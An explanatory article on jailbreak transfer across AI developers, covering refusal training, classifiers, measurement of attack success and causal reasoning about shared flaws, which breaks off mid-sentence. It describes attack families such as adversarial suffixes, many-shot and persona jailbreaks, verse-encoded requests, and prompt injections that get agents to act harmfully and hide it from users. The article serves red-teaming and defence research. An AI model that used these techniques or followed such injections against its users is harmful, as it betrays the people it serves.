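# Transfer of Jailbreaks and Adversarial Attacks across Models from Rival Developers

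## How chat models learn to refuse, and what a jailbreak is

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to give help that its developer trained it to refuse, such as instructions for making a weapon. The companies behind the best-known chat models, including OpenAI (GPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini) and Meta (Llama), compete with one another, and each has its own safety staff. Yet some prompts that defeat one company's model also defeat its rivals' models, sometimes without changes. Researchers disagree about what this overlap implies. Their disagreement depends on how models learn to refuse, which is not the aim of the first and largest stage of training.

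### From predicting text to answering requests

Developers build a chat model in stages. In the first, pretraining, a neural network learns to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text from the tokens before it. This training adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text for that model. The sources include Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), pages that OpenAI's own crawler gathered between about 2013 and May 2026, and synthetic text written by other AI models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a similar mixture.

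A pretrained network continues text, even when that isn't what the user asked for. Given a question, it may answer or produce five more questions, since web pages contain both. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI described this mismatch in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), along with a remedy that developers still broadly follow. They hired 40 contractors, who first wrote good answers to sample prompts. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3 on these demonstrations, which means they continued its training on a small, chosen dataset, in this case about 13,000 prompts. Training on example answers is called supervised fine-tuning, or instruction tuning when the examples are instructions paired with good responses.

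Next the contractors ranked several outputs for the same prompt, and the researchers trained a second network, the reward model, to predict the rankings. Finally, the language model wrote answers, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model's weights (also called parameters) to make high-scoring answers more likely. People preferred the outputs of a model trained this way with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. Training on a few tens of thousands of prompts changed the network's behavior a great deal but did not remove what it had learned from the web, including dangerous knowledge.

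Developers have since varied the later steps. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) showed how to train without a reward model, using pairs of preferred and rejected answers to directly make the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. Another variant, which *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines, keeps reinforcement learning but replaces the reward model with a fixed rule, which suits tasks such as mathematics where a program can check the answer. *Olmo 3* (2025) documents a model family with a fully public recipe, which follows the typical order of pretraining, supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reused the recipe, reports 2.1 million fine-tuning examples and 150,000 preference pairs.

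### Refusal training

Refusal enters through these same stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer mixes harmful requests, each paired with a polite refusal, into the ordinary examples. For a request $x$ and a target answer made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$, training minimizes

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the model gives to the next token. The formula is the same for a refusal as for a cake recipe. A refusal is one more text to imitate, and the model has to pick up from the examples which requests call for it. Surprisingly little data will do: *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), drawing on earlier experiments, gives a rule of thumb that a training set with about 5% refusals often produces safe responses to about 95% of toxic prompts. In preference optimization the developer can make the refusal the preferred answer and the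 harmful reply the rejected one. One of the safety datasets in the OLMo 3 recipe supplies 10,957 examples to the first stage and 2,203 pairs to the second.

The OLMo 3 developers released the model after each training stage, so outsiders can see where refusal appears. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested the 7-billion-parameter versions on harmful requests from a benchmark called SORRY-Bench. The pretrained network gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of them, which fell to 3.0% after supervised fine-tuning. Preference optimization then raised the rate, and reinforcement learning lowered it again, to 3.9% in the finished Instruct model. On a second benchmark, the rate was 35.4% for the pretrained network, 4.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 9.8% in the finished model. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns by imitation,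 therefore produced almost all of the reduction in unsafe answers, and the later stages, which also serve other goals, reversed a little of it.

A model that does well on benchmark requests may still respond differently when a user rewords one. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, argue that fine-tuning on refusals teaches a model to react to linguistic cues in the training requests. Some of those cues are harmless, so the model also refuses harmless questions that contain them. Models also make the opposite error and answer harmful requests that are worded harmlessly. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, give an example from the company's o3 model. Two prompts asked for the same technical details about setting off pyrotechnic material from a distance. The model refused the one that sounded like a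 request for instructions and fully answered the one that read like an engineering exercise.

OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give safe answers rather than to sort requests into permitted and forbidden. During reinforcement learning, each answer to a safety-related prompt gets a safety score $s$ and a helpfulness score $h$, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product, $h \cdot s$. A severely unsafe answer earns nothing however helpful it is, while a partial answer that leaves out the dangerous detail can still earn something. In a comparison of two models that differed only in safety training, this method reduced unsafe answers to ambiguous prompts but made little difference on openly malicious ones.

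Many current models also write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, a behavior that also comes from reinforcement learning. OpenAI says this helps its models apply safety rules. But when Latif and colleagues switched reasoning on and off in small open models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, without changing the weights, they found that reasoning increased unsafe answers at all four sizes. The rate rose from 47.1% to 52.8% in the smallest model and from 18.3% to 20.0% in the largest, where the difference was not statistically significant. These results are compatible with OpenAI's claim because OpenAI trains its models to reason specifically about safety rules.

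Training also affects how well refusal holds up under attack. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI credits new training techniques with raising the refusal rate on its set of cybersecurity jailbreaks from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra. Researchers outside the large companies are wary of calling the problem solved. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026), Nguyen, Dras and Naseem applied three methods of refusal training to models from Meta, Google and Alibaba. None produced a refusal mechanism that was spread widely through the network, preserved general ability and allowed small corrections.

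### Safeguards around the model

*Every Sample Counts* (2026) divides protections into two families, training and filtering at the time of use. A company that runs a model on its own servers can add external safeguards, separate programs that work whether or not the model itself refuses. The most common kind is the safety classifier, a smaller AI system that labels text as acceptable or not. The design in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) has two, one for the user's input and one for the model's output as it appears. An attacker can disguise a request in many ways, but the harmful answer must still appear in some readable form, which the output classifier can block. The input classifier is also meant to catch prompts that try to get around the output classifier.

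When a classifier flags a request to Claude Fable 5, the system diverts the request to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that at launch almost all biology questions were diverted, including harmless ones, and that an update two months later cut these diversions by about 85%. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI also uses another type of classifier, which monitors the network's internal activity as it writes and can interrupt an unsafe answer. OpenAI also runs systems that look for suspicious patterns across many conversations. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) uses the term "defence-in-depth" for this layering, which is meant to limit the damage when any one layer fails.

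The same weights can therefore behave differently as products. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are a single network. Anthropic sells the first to everyone, with extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, and offers the second to vetted users with looser ones. The meaning of a jailbreak result depends on which safeguards were in place during the test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports jailbreak tests on the main model without the production safeguards, and notes that these tests measure only one layer. An attack that succeeds in them has defeated the model's training, but it would also have to get past the filters to succeed against the full product.

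### Open and closed weights

Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can download and run the models. These open-weight models include Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and OLMo. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 are closed, so users send text to the developer's servers and get text back.

An open model usually relies only on the refusal training in its weights, because whoever runs it can leave out external safeguards. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a summary of the International AI Safety Report 2026, says that misuse of open-weight models is also harder to prevent and trace.

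The second consequence also affects closed models. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak research, distinguish "white-box" attackers, who can see a model's weights, from "black-box" attackers, who see only its replies. A white-box attacker can calculate how each small change to a prompt alters the probability of a harmful answer, and can try as many changes as the hardware allows, with no company monitoring the attempts or able to close an account. On a hosted service, the same attacker would have to learn from refusals one query at a time while being monitored. To avoid this, the attacker can develop the prompt on an open model that stands in for the closed one, then send the finished prompt to the closed model. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, give this as the reason that transfer, the success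 of an attack on a model other than the one it came from, is a security concern. They also call transfer inconsistent and hard to predict.

### Jailbreaks and how researchers count them

An adversarial attack is an input designed to make a model behave wrongly, and a jailbreak is one kind. In Xu and colleagues' formal definition, the attacker starts with a harmful request $P$ that the model would normally refuse and transforms it into a prompt $T(P)$. The attack succeeds if the model's answer to $T(P)$ fulfills the intent of $P$. Whoever checks the answer must therefore compare it with $P$, since $T(P)$ may look like a different request.

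In a prompt injection, the attacker is usually a third party and the victim is the user. The attacker hides instructions in material that the model will read, such as a web page or an email, and the model then acts against the user. OpenAI calls this "indirect" prompt injection. In what it calls "direct" injection, users try to override a developer's instructions, which is closer to a jailbreak.

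Three families of jailbreak matter most for transfer. An adversarial suffix is a string, often meaningless to people, that an attacker finds by computer search and adds to the end of a request to defeat refusal. The best-known search methods need a model's weights, so attackers run them on open models. Many-shot prompting fills a long prompt with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests, so that the model continues the pattern. It needs no search or weights, but the model must accept long inputs. A persona jailbreak asks the model to speak as a character without the model's usual limits. Human attackers often use this method. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) analyzed a red-teaming challenge (a contest to break models) and found impersonation and fictional scenarios in 51% of the adversarial dialogues.

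Attacks are usually measured by their attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that a model answers harmfully under the attack. The judge is the person, rule or model that decides whether an answer counts as harmful, and the choice of judge can change the ASR greatly. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on three open models with 50 requests each. One attack translated the requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. A judge that counted any answer without a refusal phrase as harmful gave this attack an ASR of 96.0%. A language model that scored how specific and convincing the answers were gave it 2.7%. The researchers also examined one model's 50 answers themselves and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

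Stricter judges also make mistakes. The scoring instructions behind the 2.7% come from the StrongREJECT benchmark, whose judge Angell and colleagues chose for its robustness. Yet *JailMeter* (2026) found that StrongREJECT's method recognized only about a quarter of the successful jailbreaks in its own test set. An ASR is almost meaningless unless the judge is named, and rates from different judges are a poor basis for comparing two companies.

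The number of attempts matters just as much. If an attack works with probability $p$ on each independent try, the chance of at least one success in $K$ tries is $1-(1-p)^K$. When $p$ is 1%, the chance over 90 tries is about 60%. Nguyen and colleagues gave Llama 2, an older Meta model, each of their 50 requests 100 times in plain wording, with no jailbreak. For half of the requests, the stricter judge found at least one harmful answer. Refusal training had made such answers rare but not impossible, so a single refusal is weak evidence that a model is safe.

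The same prompt might defeat models that rival companies built separately because of a flaw in the methods they share, or because of what each company does with those methods. Angell and colleagues suspect a basic flaw in how these networks represent text internally, which would be a problem for every developer that builds models this way. The research nonprofit FAR.AI emphasizes the companies' choices, writing in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), "Security today is a choice, not a limit of technology."

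## What it means for an attack to transfer

Much of the evidence in this dispute comes from transfer experiments, but researchers use the word "transfer" for at least four different results. In the strict sense, an attack transfers when text developed on one model, the source, also succeeds unchanged on another, the target. Researchers also use the word when a technique works on a second model after rewording, when one template gets a single model to comply with many requests it would otherwise refuse, and when a new search against each model finds a successful attack on every one. Each result supports a different conclusion about whether the models' vulnerabilities have a common cause.

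### Four results, one word

The red-teaming company Gray Swan AI held a competition in which participants tried to use prompt injections to make AI agents take harmful actions and conceal them from the user. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models from nine developers. Attacks succeeded against every model, with success rates from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The results show that none of the nine developers had solved the problem. But because participants could write new text for each model, the successful attacks could have exploited a different flaw in each.

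*Climbing the Hill* (2026) uses the term in a closely related sense. It reports "strong cross-target transferability" for a language model that researchers trained to attack one system and then reused against others. The model's skill carried over, but no particular text had to, because the model writes new injections for each target. A fixed, generic injection scored 0% against most of the same targets.

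Dziemian and colleagues also tested transfer in the strict sense by replaying 2,679 successful attacks unchanged on every model. About 53% succeeded on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL 235B and 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5. When identical text defeats separately built models, they must share something that makes them respond to it, so this kind of result can reveal the most about a specific shared cause. It reveals more when the text is a meaningless string, because there is no obvious reason for such a string to affect two models alike. A persuasive paragraph in English might work on anything that reads English and follows instructions. The shared cause might also be overlapping training data, or one model having learned from another's outputs.

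A technique can recur across models even where its exact wording fails to transfer. The most successful strategy in the competition was to imitate the model's own reasoning, and it worked on OpenAI's, Anthropic's and open-weight models. In the replays it did slightly worse than other strategies, possibly because models format their reasoning differently. Recurrence suggests that the models share a type of weakness, but not necessarily the same flaw. Techniques also recur partly because attackers try the tricks they already know on every model.

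A universal jailbreak is one template that works for most harmful requests in a domain (FAR.AI sets the bar at 75% of questions, according to *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with FAR.AI co-founder Adam Gleave). On its own, such a template is evidence only that one model's refusals of many different requests depend on something a single prompt can switch off. Dziemian and colleagues use "universal" more broadly, for near-identical attacks that worked in several scenarios and on several models. Their largest group contains 63 attacks, which succeeded in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models, and they suspect a weakness in shared features such as instruction-following training. But a single participant contributed all 63, and the analysis included only successful attacks, so although the template clearly transfers well with small edits, we can't tell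 how often it failed.

### Measuring transfer

The simplest measure is the raw ASR on the target, but the target might have answered some of the requests even without the attack. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, therefore subtract the target's ASR without the attack and count negative results as zero. Other researchers define transferability by how many of the attacks that worked on the source also work on the target, as in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025).

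To see how the measures relate, suppose an attacker adds the same suffix to 100 harmful requests and succeeds with 80 of them on the source. The target answers 10 of the requests without the suffix and 25 with it. Of those 25, 20 also succeeded on the source.

| | Target answers | Target does not answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack worked on source | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| Attack failed on source | 5 | 15 | 20 |
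| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

The raw ASR on the target is 25%, 15 percentage points above the no-attack baseline. The target answered 20 of the 80 requests where the attack worked on the source and 5 of the 20 where it failed, which is 25% in both cases. Knowing whether the attack worked on the source for a given request therefore doesn't help predict whether it will work on the target. The suffix did affect the target, since answers rose from 10 to 25, but the two models failed on the same requests no more often than expected by chance. If all 25 answers had been among the 80, the two rates would have been 31% and 0%. Even that gap wouldn't prove a shared flaw, because milder requests are easier to get past any model.

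The rate among source successes also doesn't account for the baseline. The 10 requests that the target answers without any attack could all be among the 20. In that case, the suffix changed the outcome for only 10 of the 80, or 12.5%.

A fair baseline allows as many tries as the attack. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) sent 160 plain requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each, at a setting that makes answers vary widely. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. An earlier study, with a similar but not identical judge, had reported 88% for its best jailbreak over about 50 tries, but had compared it with a baseline from single answers. Some of the "harmful" requests, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps, were hardly harmful, which raises the baseline further.

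Angell and colleagues collect ten answers to each attack from each model and use the mean score on the source to predict the best score on the target. Taking the best of ten answers makes it easier for an attack to count as a success on the target. Their measure is the probability that a randomly chosen attack that succeeds on the target had a higher source score than one that fails, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 means the source score does not help predict success on the target, and the invented example scores exactly 0.5.

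An attack can fail when researchers repeat it on the same model it was developed on. In Gray Swan's replays, attacks on the Claude and GPT models worked again on the same model only somewhat more than half the time. A transfer rate of 40% would mean nearly complete transfer if the repeat rate were 50%, but much less complete transfer if it were 100%. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports both rates for suffixes developed on a small Qwen model, which worked 61.3% of the time on that model and 24.7% of the time on a larger one from the same family.

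The direction of transfer matters too. In the *TRAP* benchmark, injections that worked on GPT-5 also worked on other models 82.5% of the time on average, compared with 39.1% for those that worked on DeepSeek-R1. Dziemian and colleagues found the same pattern. The 44 attacks in their sample that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44 to 81% of the time on each of the other models, while none of those that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Opus. They conclude that attacks that succeed on robust models exploit more fundamental weaknesses. The pattern may also arise because only the strongest attacks work on a robust model, while many kinds work on a weak one. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which reports an earlier competition, infers "underlying shared vulnerabilities" from high transfer rates, but those rates could also reflect strong attacks and weak targets.

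The measured rate of transfer can depend on which attacks are in the denominator. *APort Vault* (2026) tested attempts to make AI agents send unauthorized payments, and ran every attack on 14 models. Of 2,809 attacks at its middle levels of difficulty, 10 single-turn and 73 multi-turn attacks defeated at least one model. None of the 10 defeated a second model, but 40 of the 73 did. The benchmark's description, "limited cross-model transfer", is fair for the full set of attacks, but it fits less well for the multi-turn attacks that defeated at least one model. Transfer also looked much more common when the count included payments that the agents requested as well as those that went through.

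### Refusal, harm and the judge

A study of Google's open-weight Gemma models shows that measured transfer depends heavily on what the judge counts. In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, Mitra (2026) ran an evolutionary search three times against each of four generations. The search altered and recombined jailbreak attempts and kept the best one for each combination of strategy, encoding and type of harm. Mitra then replayed each resulting collection on the other three generations. A small Llama model judged each answer, labeling it for refusal and for harmful content.

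The first version of the study counted every answer that wasn't a refusal as a success. A revision in November 2026 also required the answer to contain harmful content, and most of the apparent transfer disappeared. The table gives the results in percent for three of the generations as targets.

| Target | Replayed attacks not refused | Replayed attacks giving harmful content | Harmful content with no attack | Harmful content after a fresh search |
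|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 | 49–52 | 4.7–7.9 | 5.2 | 21.3 |
| Gemma 3 | 44–46 | 4.5–6.7 | 11.3 | 33.7 |
| Gemma 4 | 14–18 | 1.4–2.8 | 4.6 | 12.3 |

Across all pairs of generations, including those with Gemma 2, between 1.4 and 7.9% of replayed attacks produced harmful content. Counting every non-refusal had overstated transfer by a factor of 6 to 16. In the no-attack column, plain requests drew harmful content from Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 more often than the replayed attacks did, and from Gemma 1 about as often. The plain requests were not the same mix as the replayed ones, so the comparison is rough, but it shows little or no gain from replaying an attack. A fresh search found many successful attacks on every generation, so the same search method broke all four models even though a successful attack on one seldom worked on another.

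Mitra replayed whole collections of attacks, including those that had failed on their source model, which lowers the transfer rates but can't explain all of the drop. About 34% of the attacks bred on Gemma 3 worked on Gemma 3, and 2.4% of the same collection worked on Gemma 4. Even if every attack that worked on Gemma 4 had also worked on Gemma 3, only about 7% of the attacks that succeeded on Gemma 3 would have transferred.

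The unrefused but harmless answers are hard to interpret. The attack may have got past refusal and the model had no harmful information to give. Or the model may not have understood the request, since many of the attacks encoded it, and a model may fail to refuse a request it can't decode. The judge is also a weak point. When Mitra had a larger Llama model check 52 of the answers, the two judges agreed about refusal 96% of the time, but the larger one confirmed only 34 of 46 harmful labels. Since all four models come from Google, the study measures transfer between generations of one product line, not between rival developers.

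When the source and target come from different developers, a judge may also make different mistakes on each. Chouldechova and colleagues express this in a formula. If a model's true attack success rate is $\alpha$, the average measured rate is

$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha),$$

where TPR is the share of truly harmful answers that the judge labels harmful and FPR is the share of harmless answers that it wrongly labels harmful. In their example, two models each have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of each model's answers. Yet one model measures at 46% and the other at 60%, because the judge leans toward missing harm in the first and toward false alarms in the second. This can happen in practice: earlier researchers had noticed that Claude 2.1 had a particular way of being safe that their judges often mistook for harm. OpenAI's move from flat refusals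 to partial, safe answers creates a similar trap. Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that the old academic habit of counting an agreeable opening as a success is now badly broken.

### What a failed transfer can hide

When an attack fails on a closed model, it is hard to tell why. Meade and colleagues, who judged answers with a safety classifier rather than by refusal phrases, concentrated on open models because a company may patch its model against published attacks without announcing it, and because outsiders can't see its filters or hidden instructions. If a published string fails on a closed service, a patch or filter may have blocked it even though the underlying network has the same weakness as the source model. Gray Swan gave the participating companies the attacks on their own models, so later replays of those attacks may partly test how well the companies used them.

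The text surrounding an attack in the prompt affects whether it succeeds, even when the model stays the same. *CounterSteer* (2026) replayed attacks from an earlier prompt-injection challenge on a Qwen model that was not a target in that challenge. With the challenge's own warnings in the prompt, 7% of the attacks succeeded. Removing two layers of warnings raised the rate to 25.4%, but keeping either layer held it near 7%.

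Failed transfers are also easy to leave out of a paper. In 2023, Zou and colleagues introduced the best-known method of searching for adversarial suffixes and reported that the suffixes transferred widely, but gave no transfer result for Llama 2 7B. When Meade and colleagues repeated part of the experiment and added that model, they found no transfer to it. The challenge behind the *CounterSteer* replays had no published transfer rate, so the later researchers had to calculate one from the released attacks.

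Selection can also make transfer look less common than it is. Dziemian and colleagues published 95 attacks on Qwen, choosing ones that had not transferred to any closed model. This is a sensible precaution, but anyone who used the set to estimate transfer to closed models would underestimate it. Their full results may overstate transfer, since participants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for the next. An attack that they list under Claude Opus 4.5 may have started out on a weaker model, so the labels "source" and "target" are less certain than they appear in a table of results.

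### Are jailbroken answers worse?

An attack can get past refusal and still damage the answer. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, a study from ETH Zurich and the University of Pennsylvania, measured this loss on questions with known answers. They instructed or fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models to refuse mathematics and biology questions, then used eight jailbreaks to get answers anyway. The jailbreak tax is the share of the original accuracy that disappears:

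$$\text{tax} = \frac{\text{original accuracy} - \text{accuracy when jailbroken}}{\text{original accuracy}}.$$

The second accuracy covers only the questions that the jailbroken model answers, so refusals don't raise an attack's measured tax. The tax ranged from almost nothing for many-shot prompting to 92% for an attack in which another language model repeatedly rewrites the prompt. It wasn't clearly related to how often an attack succeeded, and it was no lower in the largest Llama model, which has 405 billion parameters. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused arithmetic problems that the researchers had reworded to involve things like bombs, and the tax on those problems reached 26%.

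In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) found a much smaller loss of performance in newer models. They tested 28 jailbreaks on Claude models with five sets of biology questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, but Claude Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% when it reasoned at maximum effort. Accuracy fell more on questions that needed more reasoning than on those that needed only recall. In a preliminary test on a longer agentic task, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training lost 40% of its performance under some of the jailbreaks.

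The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Zhu and colleagues used fixed templates, which leave the question intact or encode it reversibly. They didn't test attacks in which a language model rewrites the prompt, the kind with the highest tax in the ETH Zurich study. They also gave each jailbreak ten ways of asking for the answer and kept the best score, as a determined attacker might. They tested only Claude models and used harmless multiple-choice questions as stand-ins for dangerous requests. Still, a developer can't count on jailbreaks to make a strong model useless to an attacker, and Zhu and colleagues advise against relying on this in safety arguments.

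The tax also makes failed transfers harder to interpret. Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks used ciphers, and Claude Opus 4.5 could decode some that Haiku 4.5 could not. If a cipher attack gets a useful answer from a strong model and nonsense from a weaker one, a strict judge will record a failed transfer, even though the weaker model may be no better at refusing.

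## The argument from transfer to the training paradigm

When the same text breaks models from several companies, one explanation is that the companies all train their models in the same way. HiddenLayer, an AI security company, drew this conclusion from a jailbreak that it said worked across models, organizations and architectures. Futurism's *Enriching Uranium With Dr. Cuddy* quotes the company as saying that such a bypass "indicates a major flaw in how LLMs are being trained and aligned". Judging that inference requires distinguishing a flaw in the shared method from a flaw in how a company uses it.

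### Paradigm or practice?

The training paradigm is the method the developers share, which is to pretrain a network to predict text and then train it to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. Organizational practices are the choices each developer makes within or around that method, including how much effort it puts into safety, which safeguards it adds, how it tests models and when it releases them. Adding examples to refusal training is a practice because the method stays the same, whereas teaching refusal from the start of pretraining would change the paradigm.

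A weakness belongs to the training paradigm if it would persist when a different developer, with different practices, used the same recipe, but would disappear if the original developer kept its practices and trained the model another way. It belongs to the developer's practices if another company could avoid it while using the same recipe. If it would persist through both changes, its cause lies elsewhere, perhaps in how people use the models.

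Some cases are harder to classify. Suppose a company's model answers a harmful request written in a simple code, which a rival's filter would have decoded and blocked. The rival uses the same training recipe but doesn't have this problem, so the weakness comes from the company's practices. But a different recipe might have produced a model that didn't need a filter. If so, the recipe is also part of the cause, even though the company could have prevented the failure without changing it.

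The company swap has to include companies that could exist, as well as those that do. Suppose that every company cuts its testing short because its rivals are about to release. Swapping one existing company for another would not remove the resulting weakness, but a company without that pressure could use the same training recipe and finish its tests, so the weakness would not be a product of the paradigm. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, describe a real gap of this kind. Companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it, but researchers have no safe and reliable way to report one. Better reporting would help every company without requiring any of them to train their models differently.

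If a filter around an unchanged model blocks an attack, the attack stops working on the product but would still work on the network inside it. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) describes the aim of such layers as preventing harm "even if the core model has vulnerabilities." Adding the filter is a change of practice that removes the product's weakness, but the network's weakness remains and may be shared by every network trained in the same way.

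Some of the disagreement about transfer comes from this ambiguity. Angell and colleagues study open-weight networks with no filters around them. FAR.AI tests hosted models and counts an attack as a jailbreak only if it gets past refusal training, filters and monitors together. Products could therefore differ widely in how hard they are to jailbreak even if every underlying network has a flaw.

### The four premises

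HiddenLayer's sentence moves directly from a shared failure to a shared flaw in training. The full argument has four premises:

1. The same attacks succeed on models from separate developers.
2. These developers are independent enough for a common failure to need a common cause.
3. The attacks work through something that the shared recipe produces.
4. Differences in practice hardly affect whether the attacks work.

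The conclusion is that the weakness belongs to the training paradigm. If the same attacks succeed on models from developers who work independently, the weakness must have a common cause. The premise about the recipe identifies that cause, which is necessary because rival models also share irrelevant features, such as the kind of chip they run on. The premise about practices rules out the possibility that the recipe only makes the weakness possible and each company's practices determine whether it occurs.

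*Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2025) contains most of this argument. The researchers tested harmful requests rewritten as verse on 25 models from nine companies. Twenty poems they wrote themselves had an average ASR of 62%. To check that the effect didn't depend on their own skill, they had a language model turn 1,200 benchmark requests into verse, which raised the ASR from 8.1% to 43.1%. A panel of three language models judged the answers, and people checked a sample. The poems had no source model, because the researchers didn't develop them on any particular one. But every model received the same text, so the results bear on the first premise in much the same way as transfer does.

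The ASR rose for all nine companies, and the researchers conclude that the phenomenon is "structural rather than provider-specific." In support, they point out that the companies use different methods of safety training, including human feedback and Anthropic's Constitutional AI, which trains a model on feedback guided by written principles. By the definitions above, these methods are variations within one recipe.

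Bisconti and colleagues explain why verse works by drawing on two causes of jailbreaks that Wei and colleagues proposed in 2023. In mismatched generalization, pretraining teaches a model to understand kinds of text, including verse, that its refusal training didn't cover. In competing objectives, the attack sets another of the model's goals, such as following instructions, against refusal. Both would follow from a training recipe that adds refusal to a network with much broader abilities, as the third premise requires. Bisconti and colleagues haven't tested this explanation by examining the networks' internals, and they don't yet know whether meter, metaphor or narrative makes the attack succeed.

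The same study also has data on whether practices matter. On the 1,200 converted requests, the ASR rose by 3.1 percentage points for Anthropic's models and by 62.2 points for the Chinese company DeepSeek's. Claude Haiku 4.5 did slightly better against verse than against prose. Bisconti and colleagues found that the company behind a model predicted its vulnerability better than the model's size or capability did. The attack succeeded against all nine companies if any rise in ASR counts as success, and against five if it has to work more than half the time. The researchers used each service with its default safety settings, so the differences between companies could come from refusal training or from filters.

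A follow-up by the same group, *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (2026), concludes that the weakness doesn't depend on any one company, architecture or set of safeguards. It calls an attack universal if it has a "non-trivial" success rate on every model family without being adapted to each one. An attack could meet that standard and still work ten times as often on one company's models as on another's. The definition is consistent with the claim that the same attacks succeed everywhere, but it doesn't establish how much companies' practices matter.

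Testing the fourth premise also requires companies whose practices differ. If four companies used the same filters and tested their models the same way, equal failure rates would be no evidence about the effect of filters or testing.

### The method of agreement

The argument follows what John Stuart Mill, in *A System of Logic* (1843), called the method of agreement. If several cases of a phenomenon have only one circumstance in common, that circumstance is probably its cause (or its effect). *A Preferred Treatment of Mill's Methods* (Van Heuveln, 2000) illustrates this with food poisoning in a student dining hall. Carla ate fries, pasta and beans, John ate steak and beans, and both fell ill. The beans were the only food they had in common, so they are the suspected cause. In the argument from transfer, the broken models correspond to the sick students, and the shared training recipe corresponds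 to the beans.

Van Heuveln lists three assumptions behind this reasoning, any of which can be false. First, the true cause has to be on the list of circumstances. If Carla and John also drank from the same contaminated jug, an investigator who didn't ask about drinks would wrongly blame the beans. The method's best-known flaw is that cases can agree in more than one respect. Rival developers might share training data, published safety methods or testing habits as well as a recipe. Second, the cause has to be the same in every case, but John's steak and Carla's pasta might both have been bad. Third, a single circumstance has to be enough to produce the effect. Beans might be harmful only in combination with something else, just as a flaw in the recipe might matter only where a company has left out a filter.

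Adding more cases helps with only some of these problems. Mill accepted that many varied cases make it unlikely that each had a separate cause. But cases that differ only in ways already known to be irrelevant add nothing, and he valued one case that rules out a possible cause above any number that don't. By this reasoning, a model from another company that uses the same training recipe, web data and published safety methods would add little evidence. A model trained on different data or by a different recipe would be much more informative.

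Mill thought that only his method of difference could establish a cause. It compares two cases that are alike in everything except one circumstance. For example, another student, Mary, ate fries and pasta, as Carla did, but no beans, and she stayed well. Ideally, the company swap and the recipe change are comparisons of this kind. But actual companies differ in many ways at once, and a full recipe change would mean retraining a large model from scratch. Testing one network with and without a filter is much easier, but this can only measure the effect of the filter.

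### An invented example with four models

Transfer is stronger evidence that the training paradigm is at fault when companies choose their practices independently. Suppose a researcher tries one attack on one model from each of four companies, and all four models break. Assume this result has a probability of 0.8 if the paradigm is at fault. If the companies' practices are at fault instead, assume each company had a probability of 0.5 of leaving the gap open. The probability that all four models break is then $0.5^4 = 0.0625$ if the companies choose independently. If they all make the same choice, perhaps because they face the same deadlines, the probability is 0.5, since either every model breaks or none does.

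The strength of the evidence is the ratio between the probability of the result under one explanation and its probability under the other. For independent and shared practices, the ratios in favor of the paradigm are

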